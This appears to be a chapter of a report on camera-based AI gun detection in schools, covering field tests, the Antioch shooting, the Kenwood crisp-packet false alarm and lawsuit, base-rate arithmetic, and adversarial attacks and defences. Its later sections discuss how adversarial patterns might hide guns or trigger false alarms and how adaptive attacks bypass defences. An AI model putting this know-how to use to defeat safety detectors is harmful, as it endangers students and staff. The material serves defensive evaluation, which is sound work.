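The missed frames matter less than the evaluator suggested, because a school needs only one alert per encounter. Seven detections in a lobby could be enough if the first came as soon as an officer walked in with a weapon. By that standard, five of the six cameras worked at least once and the first car-park camera failed completely. The district did not count how often the officers came into view, so the test did not produce a detection rate per frame or per encounter.

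The failures had several possible causes. In the first car park, one officer with a rifle stood where the camera recorded only about 20 pixels per foot, and the evaluator did not expect a detection there. At that density, a full-sized handgun seen from the side is about 13 pixels long. Low pixel density can't explain why Omnilert missed the other officer, who was much closer. The evaluator wondered whether the camera's own software had interfered by drawing boxes on the picture before Omnilert received it. In the lobby, the camera's position explained why Omnilert detected nothing at the door, but Omnilert also missed a clearly visible rifle and reported only a handgun in the foreground.

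The test took place on one morning, used software that is now four years old, and recorded no false alerts from ordinary school life. It is still useful because the district used its own cameras, including an old one and a cheap one, in the places where it needed them to work.

### Small guns and poor pictures

A laboratory test can separate causes of failure that a walk-through mixes together. Corral-Sanz (2024), in *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, trained a YOLOv5 detector on clear pictures of handguns and long guns, then measured how many of 1,024 guns it found in 892 test pictures that software had degraded. A detection counted if its confidence was at least 0.5 and its box overlapped the true one by at least 0.45, measured as intersection over union.

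| Test pictures | Handguns found | Long guns found |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 74.1% | 92.2% |
| 1% of pixels turned black or white | 40.8% | 71.5% |
| 2% of pixels turned black or white | 21.3% | 57.0% |
| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 5.0% | 25.3% |
| One black square covering 30% of the picture | 61.8% | 82.0% |
| Two black squares covering 15% each | 66.7% | 85.8% |
| Slight blur (3-pixel filter) | 71.3% | 91.6% |
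| Heavier blur (13-pixel filter) | 65.9% | 87.1% |

The detector missed a quarter of the handguns even in clear pictures. Corral-Sanz attributes the gap between handguns and long guns to handguns' smaller size and greater variety. Surveillance video makes the size problem worse. The detector's input is 416 × 416 pixels, so software must shrink a frame 1,920 pixels wide by a factor of 4.6. A handgun on a person 200 pixels tall would shrink from 23 pixels long to 5. A system can avoid this by dividing the frame into tiles and examining each at full resolution, but this requires more computation.

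Scattered black and white pixels, known as salt-and-pepper noise, impaired detection far more than the study's other distortions, which included darkening and shrinking the pictures. However, the strengths of different distortions are hard to compare, since no obvious amount of blur matches 5% noise. The detector was also trained without noisy pictures, and a company that trains on real surveillance footage should get better results. Noise in a dark corridor also usually looks different, because it changes most pixels slightly rather than a few completely.

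The noise lowered the detector's confidence more than it reduced its ability to locate guns. At the 5% noise level, the share of all guns found fell from 83% to 15%, but mean average precision, which also counts boxes scored below the 0.5 threshold, fell only from 0.90 to 0.52. The detector must therefore still have drawn low-scoring boxes around many of the guns it missed. A lower threshold would recover some of them, but it would also flag more harmless objects.

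The detector made 73 false reports on the clear pictures. At the highest noise level it made only 22, because it reported less of everything, but with a single black square it made 240. Some of those 240 may be badly placed boxes around partly hidden guns. An obstruction can therefore cause both missed guns and false reports, while noise mostly causes missed guns.

These counts cannot be used to predict how often the detector would raise a false alarm in a school, because the test set consisted of pictures with guns and nearly all school footage contains none.

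### Antioch High School: a gun outside the detector's view

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but did not detect the pistol.

Omnilert told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the student did not brandish the weapon in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". The company has since recommended that schools enable detection on every eligible camera where feasible. Both statements suggest that some of the school's cameras were not running the software, but they don't establish whether one of those cameras recorded the gun.

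If Omnilert's account is correct, the shooting is not evidence about its detector's accuracy, because even a better model would not have received a picture of the gun. Critics of the district's security told Undark that a metal detector, which the school did not have, would probably have found the gun. Unlike a camera system, which can detect a gun only after somebody takes it out, a metal detector can find a hidden gun at the door.

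By then there may be very little time left. Undark reports a claim that systems of this kind take under five seconds from capturing the image to sending officers, but does not say who measured it. In the Baltimore County false alarm, the district's staff took one to two minutes to review the alert. The shooting at Antioch lasted 17 seconds. Even with full coverage and an alert that began at the first shot, a review that long would have finished after the shooting stopped. The alert could still have helped the police response and warned other parts of the building.

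### Kenwood High School: a cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Omnilert reported that he might have a gun. He had been eating a packet of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline for the evening:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
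| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives |

The police arrived 17 minutes after the officials cancelled the alert. They drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and found only the crisp packet.

Human verification failed at Omnilert, then succeeded when three officials cancelled the alert. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert said its team had verified the image because it closely resembled somebody holding a gun. The company blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it, and insisted that most people would still see a gun. Allen said the image, which police showed him, looked like a bag of chips.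 The officials evidently didn't think it showed a gun either.

Their decision closed the alert in Omnilert but did not remove the copies on other people's phones. The principal then made a separate report to the school's police officer. By the time it reached the responding officers, the report was of a "suspicious person with a weapon", in the district's words.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education issued its report that November. According to The Baltimore Banner, investigators found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them that she noticed the message only after the police had cleared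 the school grounds.

The Inspector General also found weak evidence of training. The district said administrators had attended in-person sessions before the system went live, but it had no attendance records. The report recommended that everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that senior staff and police train twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police become involved.

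Sending an alert to many people makes sense if the main fear is that one person will overlook a real gun. The Maryland Center for School Safety describes the practice as redundancy. But each additional recipient may also act on an alert that has been cancelled. Suppose each of 15 people independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. The chance that at least one of them would call is 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5% per cancelled alert. The true chance must be far lower, since the district has had thousands of alerts and Kenwood is the only such police response in these accounts. Still, with many recipients and many alerts, a lapse that is rare for any one person becomes a realistic risk for a whole district.

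The Inspector General concluded that the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and not to the packet alone. This is compatible with Omnilert's explanation, which included the way he held the packet. But the conclusion should be treated with caution, because neither account mentions anyone rerunning the software on an altered image, such as one with the packet removed, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

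The other conclusion is that Omnilert "did not show any bias". Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The Baltimore Banner attributes the finding to the software not considering race or gender and focusing only on moving objects. That rules out one kind of bias, but a detector can make more mistakes about some groups than others without receiving their race as an input, for instance if its training pictures showed some skin tones more often or more clearly. Checking this would require comparing false-alert rates between groups, and none of the accounts describes such a comparison.

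### What the Kenwood lawsuit alleges

On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three friends who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal, a safety official and police officers. Their claims go further than the Inspector General's findings as reported, and no court has ruled on them. Early reports focused on Allen, but the complaint alleges that eight officers arrived, forced all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

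IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026) reports further allegations that the alert had a 90% confidence rating, and that the principal took a screenshot of Allen with the packet and sent it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police. After the search, the principal and the school officer allegedly joked by text about the mistake. According to WMAR-2 News, the students also claim that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

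The main factual dispute is whether the principal knew about the cancellation. In WMAR-2 News' summary of the complaint, she "overrode" it, which implies that she knew. She told the Inspector General that she had not noticed it. The notification system shares much of the blame if she missed the cancellation, but if she knew about it, the problem is more that the district let one administrator restart a response that its safety office had stopped.

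Omnilert has apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system and the police declined to comment on the case. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* repeats an earlier statement in which Omnilert said the system had "operated as designed". That is accurate only if "the system" means the software and the two reviews, and not what happened to copies of the alert after the second review.

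The students want the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

### Lawton Chiles Middle School: a clarinet

In December 2025, a student's clarinet caused a lockdown at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida. ZeroEyes' software mistook the instrument for a gun, and the human reviewers let the alert through.

Omnilert's reviewers had made a similar mistake at Kenwood, but there the district's staff corrected it. Where the vendor's reviewer is the last check, nobody can correct a mistake before the alert goes out. A reviewer also sees roughly the same picture as the detector, so if the light, the angle and the way somebody holds an object make it look like a gun, they may fool both. A reviewer who has seconds to decide, and who knows that rejecting a real gun could lead to deaths, also has good reason to forward a doubtful image.

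### Why most alerts can be false when the detector rarely errs

False alerts also dominate simply because visible guns are extremely rare in schools. Consider a hypothetical district where people pass a camera 100,000 times a day, or 18 million times over a 180-day school year, and only one of those encounters involves a visible gun. Suppose the system detects a visible gun 95% of the time and wrongly raises an alert in 1 of every 10,000 harmless encounters. Over the year, it would produce about 1,800 false alerts and at most one correct alert.

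That small error rate still produces 1,800 false alerts a year, or ten a day, compared with an average of 0.95 real ones. About 1 alert in 1,900 is real. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

$$P(\text{gun} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of encounters that involve a visible gun; *s* is the chance that the system detects such a gun; and *f* is the chance of an alert in a harmless encounter. When *b* is much smaller than *f*, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first, so most alerts are false even if *s* is close to 100%.

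Raising the confidence threshold reduces *f*, but it also reduces *s*. The next table shows one hypothetical set of trade-offs for the same district.

| False alerts per harmless encounter | Chance of detecting a visible gun | False alerts a year | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 18,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1,800 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 180 | 1 in 226 |
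| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 18 | 1 in 37 |

In the last row, the system misses half the visible guns, and 36 out of 37 alerts are still false. A company that considers a missed gun the worst outcome would choose one of the upper rows and leave people to deal with the false alerts.

The real figures from Baltimore County fit this pattern, but news reports describe them in two ways. The Baltimore Banner writes that, according to the Inspector General, fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts required notifying the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports this as a finding that more than 99% were false positives, and The New Republic does much the same. These statements aren't equivalent, because an alert about a toy gun or a police officer's pistol may need no police response even though the software has recognised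 a gun or a good copy of one. The share of alerts caused by objects like crisp packets could therefore be lower than 99%.

The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. The software runs on 7,000 cameras according to the district, or 9,500 according to the Inspector General. If the lawyer's figure is right, each camera averages about one false alert every 19 to 26 months, depending on which camera count is used. A school that tested a single camera for a week would probably see no false alerts and might conclude that the system is rarely wrong.

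The base rate also affects what a confidence score means. Suppose a developer adjusts the scores using a test in which half of the boxes contain guns, so that 90% of the boxes with a score of 90% contain one. That score is then nine times as common for guns as for harmless objects. In a school where only 1 in 10,000 of the objects examined is a gun, the odds that an object with this score is a gun are 9 to 9,999, a probability of less than 0.1%. An officer who read the 90% rating alleged in the Kenwood lawsuit as a 90% chance of a gun would therefore greatly overestimate the danger.

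Human reviewers can remove most false alerts. The invented district's second scenario has 1,800 false alerts a year. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless images and correctly confirm 98% of the real guns, 18 false alerts a year reach the police, but about 19 in 20 confirmed alerts are still false. If a second team with the same error rates checked the confirmed alerts, and its mistakes were independent of the first team's, a false alert would reach the police about once every five and a half years, and most confirmed alerts would be real.

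However, two teams looking at the same picture are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If the second team also confirmed half of the harmless images that had fooled the first, nine false alerts a year would reach the police, and only about 1 in 11 confirmed alerts would be real.

Each review also adds a chance of rejecting a real gun. With two teams, the share of visible guns that never lead to a confirmed alert rises from 5% to about 9%, even if the reviewers stay alert. Staying alert may be difficult when nearly everything they see is harmless. A reviewer who rejected every image without looking would be right 99.95% of the time, so a good record on false alerts is no evidence that the reviewer would recognise a gun.

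## Direct evidence on adversarial attacks against weapon detection

Nobody was trying to fool the software in any of these school incidents, and how well a gun-detection camera would work against a deliberate attempt is largely unknown. No one appears to have published a test of a physical adversarial object against a camera-based gun detector, whether a commercial product or a research model, or a digital attack optimised against one. Papers on gun detection mostly report accuracy on ordinary pictures, while papers on adversarial attacks have concentrated on people, vehicles and road signs.

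Vendors may have run private tests, so the lack of published tests doesn't show that the products are either safe or easy to fool. Until such tests are published, any estimate of the threat has to be inferred from related research.

### The nearest tests

The closest published result to hiding a gun from a commercial model is still an altered picture of machine guns that Google's Cloud Vision service labeled as a helicopter in 2017. LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) reports that the team could submit pictures but received scores for only a few likely labels. The team estimated the gradient from those scores, using 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier black-box methods needed. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the conference paper on this work, describes the attack as targeted.

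*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) extended such attacks to image-detection services on the major cloud platforms, again without any knowledge of the models. The attacks needed a few thousand queries, whereas earlier studies had used millions. *Adversarial Attacks on Artificial Intelligence of Things-based Operational Technologies in Theme Parks* is more relevant to security cameras because it attacked three models that classify surveillance footage of crimes, although these models do not detect weapons.

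| System | What the attacker could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | Scores for a few labels | Guns labelled as probably a helicopter |
| Cloud image-detection services | Answers to a few thousand queries | Success close to 100% in some cases |
| EfficientNet on crime footage | The video frames | Accuracy fell from 87% to 61% |
| ResNet on crime footage | The video frames | Accuracy fell from 83% to 59% |
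| MobileNet on crime footage | The video frames | Accuracy fell from 81% to 55% |
| YOLOv5 gun detector | No attacker, only random noise | Handguns found fell from 74% to 5% |

The last row is the distortion test by Corral-Sanz, the only test in the table that used a dedicated gun detector. Optimised changes did far more damage than random ones in tests on handwritten digits, pedestrians and robots. Somebody who knew this detector's internals and could edit its input could therefore very probably hide guns from it with changes much less visible than the noise. Nobody appears to have tried this.

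*X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial physical objects degraded the performance of prohibited-item detectors in baggage-screening tests, including one on a commercial X-ray inspection system.

### Changing a file and changing an object

Every attack in the table requires the attacker to edit a picture after the camera has taken it. In a school, that would mean breaking into the camera network, a kind of attack that RAND left out of its study.

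A person in front of the camera controls far less of the picture than a digital attacker does. A detector with a 416 × 416 pixel input receives 519,168 numbers per frame, and a digital attacker can change all of them. If a person is 200 pixels tall in the original frame, a handgun on them is only about 5 pixels long in that input, and its bounding box contains about 50 of those numbers. Even at full resolution, the box would contain about 1,100. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on defending detectors against physical attacks, calls changes to every pixel of an image "impractical in the physical world".

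A digital attacker can also compute a new change for each frame, whereas a physical object has the same surface for the whole encounter. Nguyen and colleagues report that attacks designed for image files usually fail when transferred to physical objects. Success against a file is therefore weak evidence that a physical version would work, while failure would be more informative because the digital attacker has the easier task.

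### Why hiding a gun would be difficult

An outsider doesn't know which model a school's vendor uses. The attacks on cloud services avoided that problem by sending the service thousands of queries, but a school alarm doesn't show its scores to people walking past. Even if it did, 3,000 physical trials at one a minute would take 50 hours, and any failed trial might bring somebody to investigate.

The attacker could instead build a pattern using another model and hope that it also works on the target. Quaranta (2025), in a thesis on drone detection, found that published patches had limited effect on new models and had to design a new attack with full access to the target. Most ready-made patterns also failed on the commercial cars. No comparable figure exists for gun detectors.

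A gun is a poor surface for an adversarial pattern. A hand covers part of it, the visible part changes as the arm moves, and the pattern must fit the gun's particular shape. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* lists obstruction and variation in the gun's size and shape among the difficulties for detectors. These conditions make an attack less useful, but it is less clear that they protect a school, because they also make guns harder to detect.

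The alarm's design also favours the defender, because later misses don't cancel an alert once the software has raised it. A hiding attack would therefore have to prevent an alert throughout the encounter. Omnilert appears to prefer a low confidence threshold, which would make this harder, because a score low enough to count as a miss in some of the clothing studies might still raise an alert.

Hiding an object is even harder when several cameras film the same person, but how much harder depends on why the attack fails. Suppose a pattern has a 40% chance of hiding an object from one camera for a whole encounter.

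| What decides success | Chance of hiding from three cameras |
|---|---|
| Chance events at each camera, all independent | 6% |
| A 50% chance that the pattern affects the model at all, then 80% at each camera | 26% |
| Only whether the pattern affects the model | 40% |

The top row is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, and the middle row is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. If every camera sends its video to the same model, a pattern that works on one camera may well work on the others. The tests on cars suggest the lower rows are more realistic, since each combination of car and pattern tended to succeed every time or never. But cameras at different angles capture different parts of an object, which brings the result closer to the top row. The 40% is illustrative, and nobody has measured the corresponding rate for a gun.

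### Whether an attacker would bother

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, considered what real attackers would do if they could choose any method. The team, from Google Brain and Princeton, reviewed well over fifty papers on defending models against small changes to images. They could not find a convincing example of a product or service that an attacker would need to fool with changes too small to notice. In most of the published scenarios, a simpler method would work.

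The main example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game* is the stop-sign comparison that RAND's researchers later used. An adversarial sign takes expertise to make and may not fool the car's model, whereas a knocked-over sign goes undetected from every angle and in every light. The paper discusses stop signs, number plates and face recognition. It doesn't apply the argument to gun cameras, but the argument extends naturally to them. Omnilert failed to detect the gun at Antioch High School even though nobody had tried to deceive it. A person planning violence has little reason to spend months on a machine-learning problem if the camera may miss the gun anyway.

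Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the detector makes an ordinary error. The rate of such errors is a useful baseline for judging other attacks. Corral-Sanz's detector missed 26% of handguns in clear pictures. If somebody put a pattern on those handguns and the detector then missed 40%, the pattern could account for only 14 percentage points. Any future test of a hiding attack on a gun detector would need to include the same guns without the pattern, or it would overstate the attack's effect.

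Attackers with little knowledge can find errors even in models that researchers have hardened. Gilmer's team tested what was then the strongest defence for a set of handwritten digits. It withstood small changes to pixel values, but its accuracy fell to zero when the team altered only unimportant background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, and half the time the team found one within six tries. These tests edited image files of digits, so they don't measure how well attacks work against cameras, but they support the claim that an attacker without expertise can exploit a model's ordinary weaknesses.

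In the paper's terms, hiding a gun is a content-constrained attack. The gun must be present and must still work, but the attacker can change anything else about the scene that people nearby will tolerate. Spam is similar because the message must still carry its advertisement. Spammers, however, send millions of messages, so they can learn from the ones that get through, and the filter's designers can learn from the ones it blocks. Somebody who brings a gun into a school is unlikely to get repeated attempts, so relying on an untested pattern is risky, but the vendor may also have no earlier attack to learn from.

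Gilmer's argument concerns what attackers are likely to prefer, and their preferences can change when a method becomes easier. Weckert, for instance, could train his shirt's pattern with Hu's published code. Hiding a person therefore already takes less expertise than it did in 2018, and Gilmer's argument doesn't rule out the same change for other objects.

### What could make hiding easier

Ian Goodfellow, who had described the fast gradient sign method in 2014, was one of Gilmer's co-authors but disagreed with part of the paper. He argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether those errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. An ordinary miss may depend on a brief combination of light and pose, which an attacker can't count on. A good adversarial pattern might cause errors more consistently. The altered signs that fooled Harman's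 test car, for example, did so on almost every lap.

The importance of these errors depends on how often attackers appear. Hardening a model against a particular kind of small change made it somewhat less accurate when there was no attack. In one of the paper's comparisons, the hardened model was better overall than an unprotected one only if attackers using that method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Among all the people who pass a school camera, the share of attackers is practically zero. But for missed guns, the relevant figure is the share of attackers among people carrying a visible gun, which is unknown.

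Shared software could cause many products to make the same errors. Research on weapon detection relies heavily on the YOLO family of object detectors. *Real Time Multi-Class Weapon and Physical Aggression Event Detection Using YOLO26* adapts one of the newest versions. Its weapon detector found 91.3% of the objects in the test, and 95.4% of its reports were correct. Training pictures overlap too, since *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* draws on open collections that researchers in this field traditionally use. Detectors that start from the same published network and train on similar pictures should share more weaknesses than unrelated detectors.

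Ultralytics' *Adversarial attacks*, a reference page from the company behind YOLO26, says that adversarial examples made for one model often fool others trained for the same task. Results vary widely, from RAND's digital attack, which lost little of its strength against an unknown model, to Hu's YOLOv2 shirt, which never fooled Faster R-CNN. Vendors generally don't disclose what their products are based on. It is reasonable to guess that some started from open-source models, but training on private surveillance footage could change a model enough that a pattern made for the original would no longer work.

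However, attacks are getting better at fooling detectors they weren't designed for. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) reports a high success rate against several detectors in digital tests. It also includes simulated and physical tests under varying light, movement and angle. *Patch of Invisibility* (2025) uses only the detector's outputs, without its gradients, and outperformed the five other black-box methods it was compared with. This approach still requires query access to the detector, which an outsider lacks in a school. Given these results and the posters that fooled two commercial cars, it is unwise to rely only on keeping the model secret.

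If someone found a pattern that fooled one vendor's model, it might work at other schools too, because hundreds can share a vendor. How widely it worked would depend on whether the schools run the same version of the model, and on their cameras and settings. No published test has examined any of these factors.

An adversarial pattern currently looks like an unreliable way for a lone outsider to hide a gun from a detector, which may miss the gun anyway through ordinary error. The risk is harder to dismiss when the attacker has a copy of the software.

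### False alarms and the people who check them

Causing a false alarm is easier for the attacker, at least as far as the software is concerned. As with false road signs, the attack needs to succeed in only one frame, or in a few consecutive frames if the alarm requires them.

The evidence that detection software can be fooled comes from systems other than gun detectors. The turtle fooled a classifier in most photographs, and posters caused cars to detect false signs. Roke, a company that assessed the security of video-surveillance AI, reports that its patches produced false positives in image classifiers, but it doesn't report a test on a gun detector. Somebody with full access to a gun detector could probably make a harmless object trigger it. Whether an outsider could do so with a commercial product is unknown.

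An object can cause false alarms without optimised colours. *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested X-ray detectors on bags containing harmless objects that resembled weapons. It calls these objects adversarial, though nobody had optimised them against a model. The model with the fewest false alarms flagged 5% of the harmless bags and found only 40.5% of the real threats. Others found more threats but raised more false alarms. X-ray images show shape and material instead of surface colour, so these rates don't apply to cameras, but a school faces the same trade-off when it sets a detection threshold.

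*The Security of IP-Based Video Surveillance Systems*, a 2020 survey, says that an attacker could raise the false-positive rate until the system becomes useless, a form of denial of service. In a school, repeated false alarms might make reviewers careless or lead administrators to raise the detection threshold, and either could lead to a missed gun later. No published case shows this happening to a gun-detection system.

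Human verification is the main barrier between a false alert and an armed response. Gilmer and colleagues write that if a traffic camera misread an altered number plate, the error would "accomplish nothing other than guaranteeing human review", because people can check the photograph. A reviewer who gets a clear picture of the turtle should likewise reject the alert at once. The crisp packet at Kenwood and the clarinet at Lawton Chiles were harder cases because the images apparently looked like guns to the vendors' reviewers as well. Ordinary look-alikes may therefore be more dangerous than objects optimised to fool only the software.

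This reasoning depends on the reviewer being able to see the object properly. People can identify the turtle in a close-up photograph, but perhaps not when it is 20 pixels long in footage of a dim corridor. Gilmer and colleagues also cite research suggesting that adversarial changes can fool people who have very little time to look. Reviewers at gun-detection companies work under that kind of time pressure, but nobody has tested whether an adversarial object would get past them.

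A rough calculation shows how much the reviewers matter. In the hypothetical district where reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of harmless images, 18 false alerts reach the police each year. If an attacker caused ten more false detections and reviewers confirmed them at the same 1% rate, the expected number of false alerts would rise by only 0.1. If the object fooled reviewers half the time, the number would rise by five. The expected number also doesn't reflect who is affected. A deliberate false alarm could single out a particular person, whereas an accidental one affects whoever happens to be there.

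The armed response at Kenwood and the lockdown at Lawton Chiles show the harm a false alarm can do. A deliberately triggered false alarm would pass through the same chain of people and phones, and a reviewer's correct decision would help only if everyone who received the alert learned of it.

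## Defences, and how to test a camera gun detector

As with attacks, most evidence on defences comes from detectors of people and everyday objects, not guns. How well a defence works depends on whether the attacker knows about it. Many tests reuse patterns optimised against the unprotected detector. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimises the pattern against the detector and its defence together, is a much harder test to pass.

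### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts attacked pictures into the detector's training data. The developer looks for network constants *θ* that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* its correct boxes and labels, *f*_θ the detector and *L* its error. The inner step finds the change *δ*, within a set limit, that raises the error most. The outer step adjusts the detector's constants θ to reduce the error on the altered picture. Training alternates between the two, so the attacks change as the detector improves.

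*PBCAT* extends this method to patches and patterned clothing. For each object in a training picture, the software places a patch at random within the object's box, divides it into small squares and keeps the half of the squares with the largest gradients, where changes harm detection most. It then adds faint noise to the whole picture, at most 4 steps on the 255-step scale. Training with patches alone gave poor protection against patterned clothing, and doubling the patches' size made it worse, perhaps because large patches hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

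A Faster R-CNN detector trained this way reached an average precision of 60.2% against the type of texture on Hu's T-shirt and 56.4% against a camouflage-style clothing pattern. Both attacks were adaptive. The first figure was 29.7 points higher than the best earlier defence achieved. Training took about as much computation as usual, because one backward pass supplies the gradients for both the attack and the network. The detector still made many errors, and it was tested on photographs and synthetic images, which are easier to control than people walking past a camera.

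Adversarial training usually makes a detector somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for YOLOv3 in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. They trained the detector further on either pictures altered by OSFD, an attack that causes errors of any kind, or a mixture that included pictures altered by EBAD, an attack that aims to change labels. The table gives mean average precision, with EBAD at its strongest setting.

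| Further training on | Unaltered pictures | OSFD attack | EBAD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Unaltered pictures | 75.8% | 8.3% | 28.1% |
| OSFD pictures | 73.5% | 69.1% | 53.5% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 68.9% | 64.8% |

The mixture lowered the score on unaltered pictures by less than 3 points and gave good protection against both attacks. In the control, shown in the second row, extra training on unaltered pictures raised the score against EBAD by 10 points, so only part of the improvement can be credited to the defence. The extra pictures probably helped because they resembled the test set more closely than the original training data did. Winter's team appear to have tested the hardened detectors only on existing attack pictures. An adaptive attacker who optimised new pictures against these detectors would probably do better.

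Zhang and colleagues at RAND saw a similar recovery in a simulated radar test. Metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. The reflectors were simple bright objects, not optimised patterns, but the result shows how quickly a known trick can lose its effect once the defender learns about it. A false alarm gives the vendor a picture to add to its training data, but a successful hiding attack may leave no sign that it happened.

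### Finding and removing patches

Another approach cleans the picture before it reaches the detector. One such defence, SAC, uses a separate network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, then completes the patch's shape and fills it in. PAD, which needs no training, searches for areas that have little to do with the rest of the scene and differ sharply from their immediate surroundings. NutNet locates areas that don't fit, using a generative model trained on ordinary pictures.

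Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on 11 person detectors, with 94 kinds of patch. Without a defence, the detectors' mean average precision under attack was 30.7%. The worst result in the table below is the lowest score for any combination of patch and detector.

| Defence | Mean average precision | Worst result | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 seconds |
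| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | About 30 seconds |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 seconds |

PAD is far too slow for live video. Even NutNet would be expensive in a large district. To check one frame a second from each of 7,000 cameras, the district would need roughly 500 machines like the one in the test. It could do without most of those machines by checking only frames with movement.

A defence can also make a detector less accurate, which the averages don't show. YOLOv7 scored 65.1% under attack without a defence and 63.7% with NutNet. In the physical test, the defences did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, scoring 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. They did better in brighter light.

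A patch remover trained on one style of pattern may miss another. *DisPatch* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to remove patches, found that SAC helped against the KU Leuven type of patch but not against natural-looking patches or Hu's clothing texture. Zheng's team attributed the difficulty with natural-looking patches to their overall statistics, which differ from those of the patches used to train the defences. Training several defences on a more varied collection improved their average precision by 15 points.

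In gun detection, a cleaning step could also erase the gun, a risk that these tests on people could not reveal. A gun in a school corridor is a small object that has little to do with the scene and contrasts with the clothing behind it, which is close to PAD's description of a patch. Any vendor that adds a cleaning step should first measure how many ordinary guns it causes the detector to miss.

Attackers who know about the cleaning step can often design an adaptive attack that gets past it. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, although defences that have complex or random components, or that rely on properties common to all patches, resist them relatively well. *PBCAT* likewise found that defences without adversarial training can be vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

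A cleaning step often contains a hard decision, such as whether to mask a pixel, which has no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that this is weak protection. The attacker can run the real cleaning step when classifying the picture and substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, which only has to point in roughly the right direction. They examined nine recent defences for classifiers, found that seven relied on blocking or confusing the gradient, and broke six of those completely and one partly.

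### Why random changes to the picture add little

Some of those defences resized, cropped or otherwise altered each picture at random before classifying it, on the theory that an attacker can't tailor a pattern to a picture that will change unpredictably. This works against a pattern optimised for one exact picture. For example, a classifier labelled an adversarial picture of a cat a "desktop computer", but stopped doing so when Athalye magnified the picture by a factor of 1.002.

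EOT removes most of that advantage because it was designed for random changes. If *r* is the defender's random alteration, drawn from a distribution *R*, the attacker adds it to the objective:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid r(t(x'))\big)\Big]$$

The attacker samples the defender's alterations along with the viewpoints and lighting, and averages the gradients as before. In the earlier two-pixel example, the second pose reversed the order of the pixels, and a defence that mirrored each picture at random would have the same effect. The change (1, −1) would gain 4 half the time and lose 4 the other half, but (1, 1) would gain 2 every time. The attacker needs to know only the range of possible alterations, not which one the defender will draw.

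Random changes still hinder an attacker, because a pattern usually has to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions. But a physical attack is already designed for many of those conditions. The turtle's designers had already allowed for rotation, colour shifts and noise, so a little random resizing would probably have made little difference.

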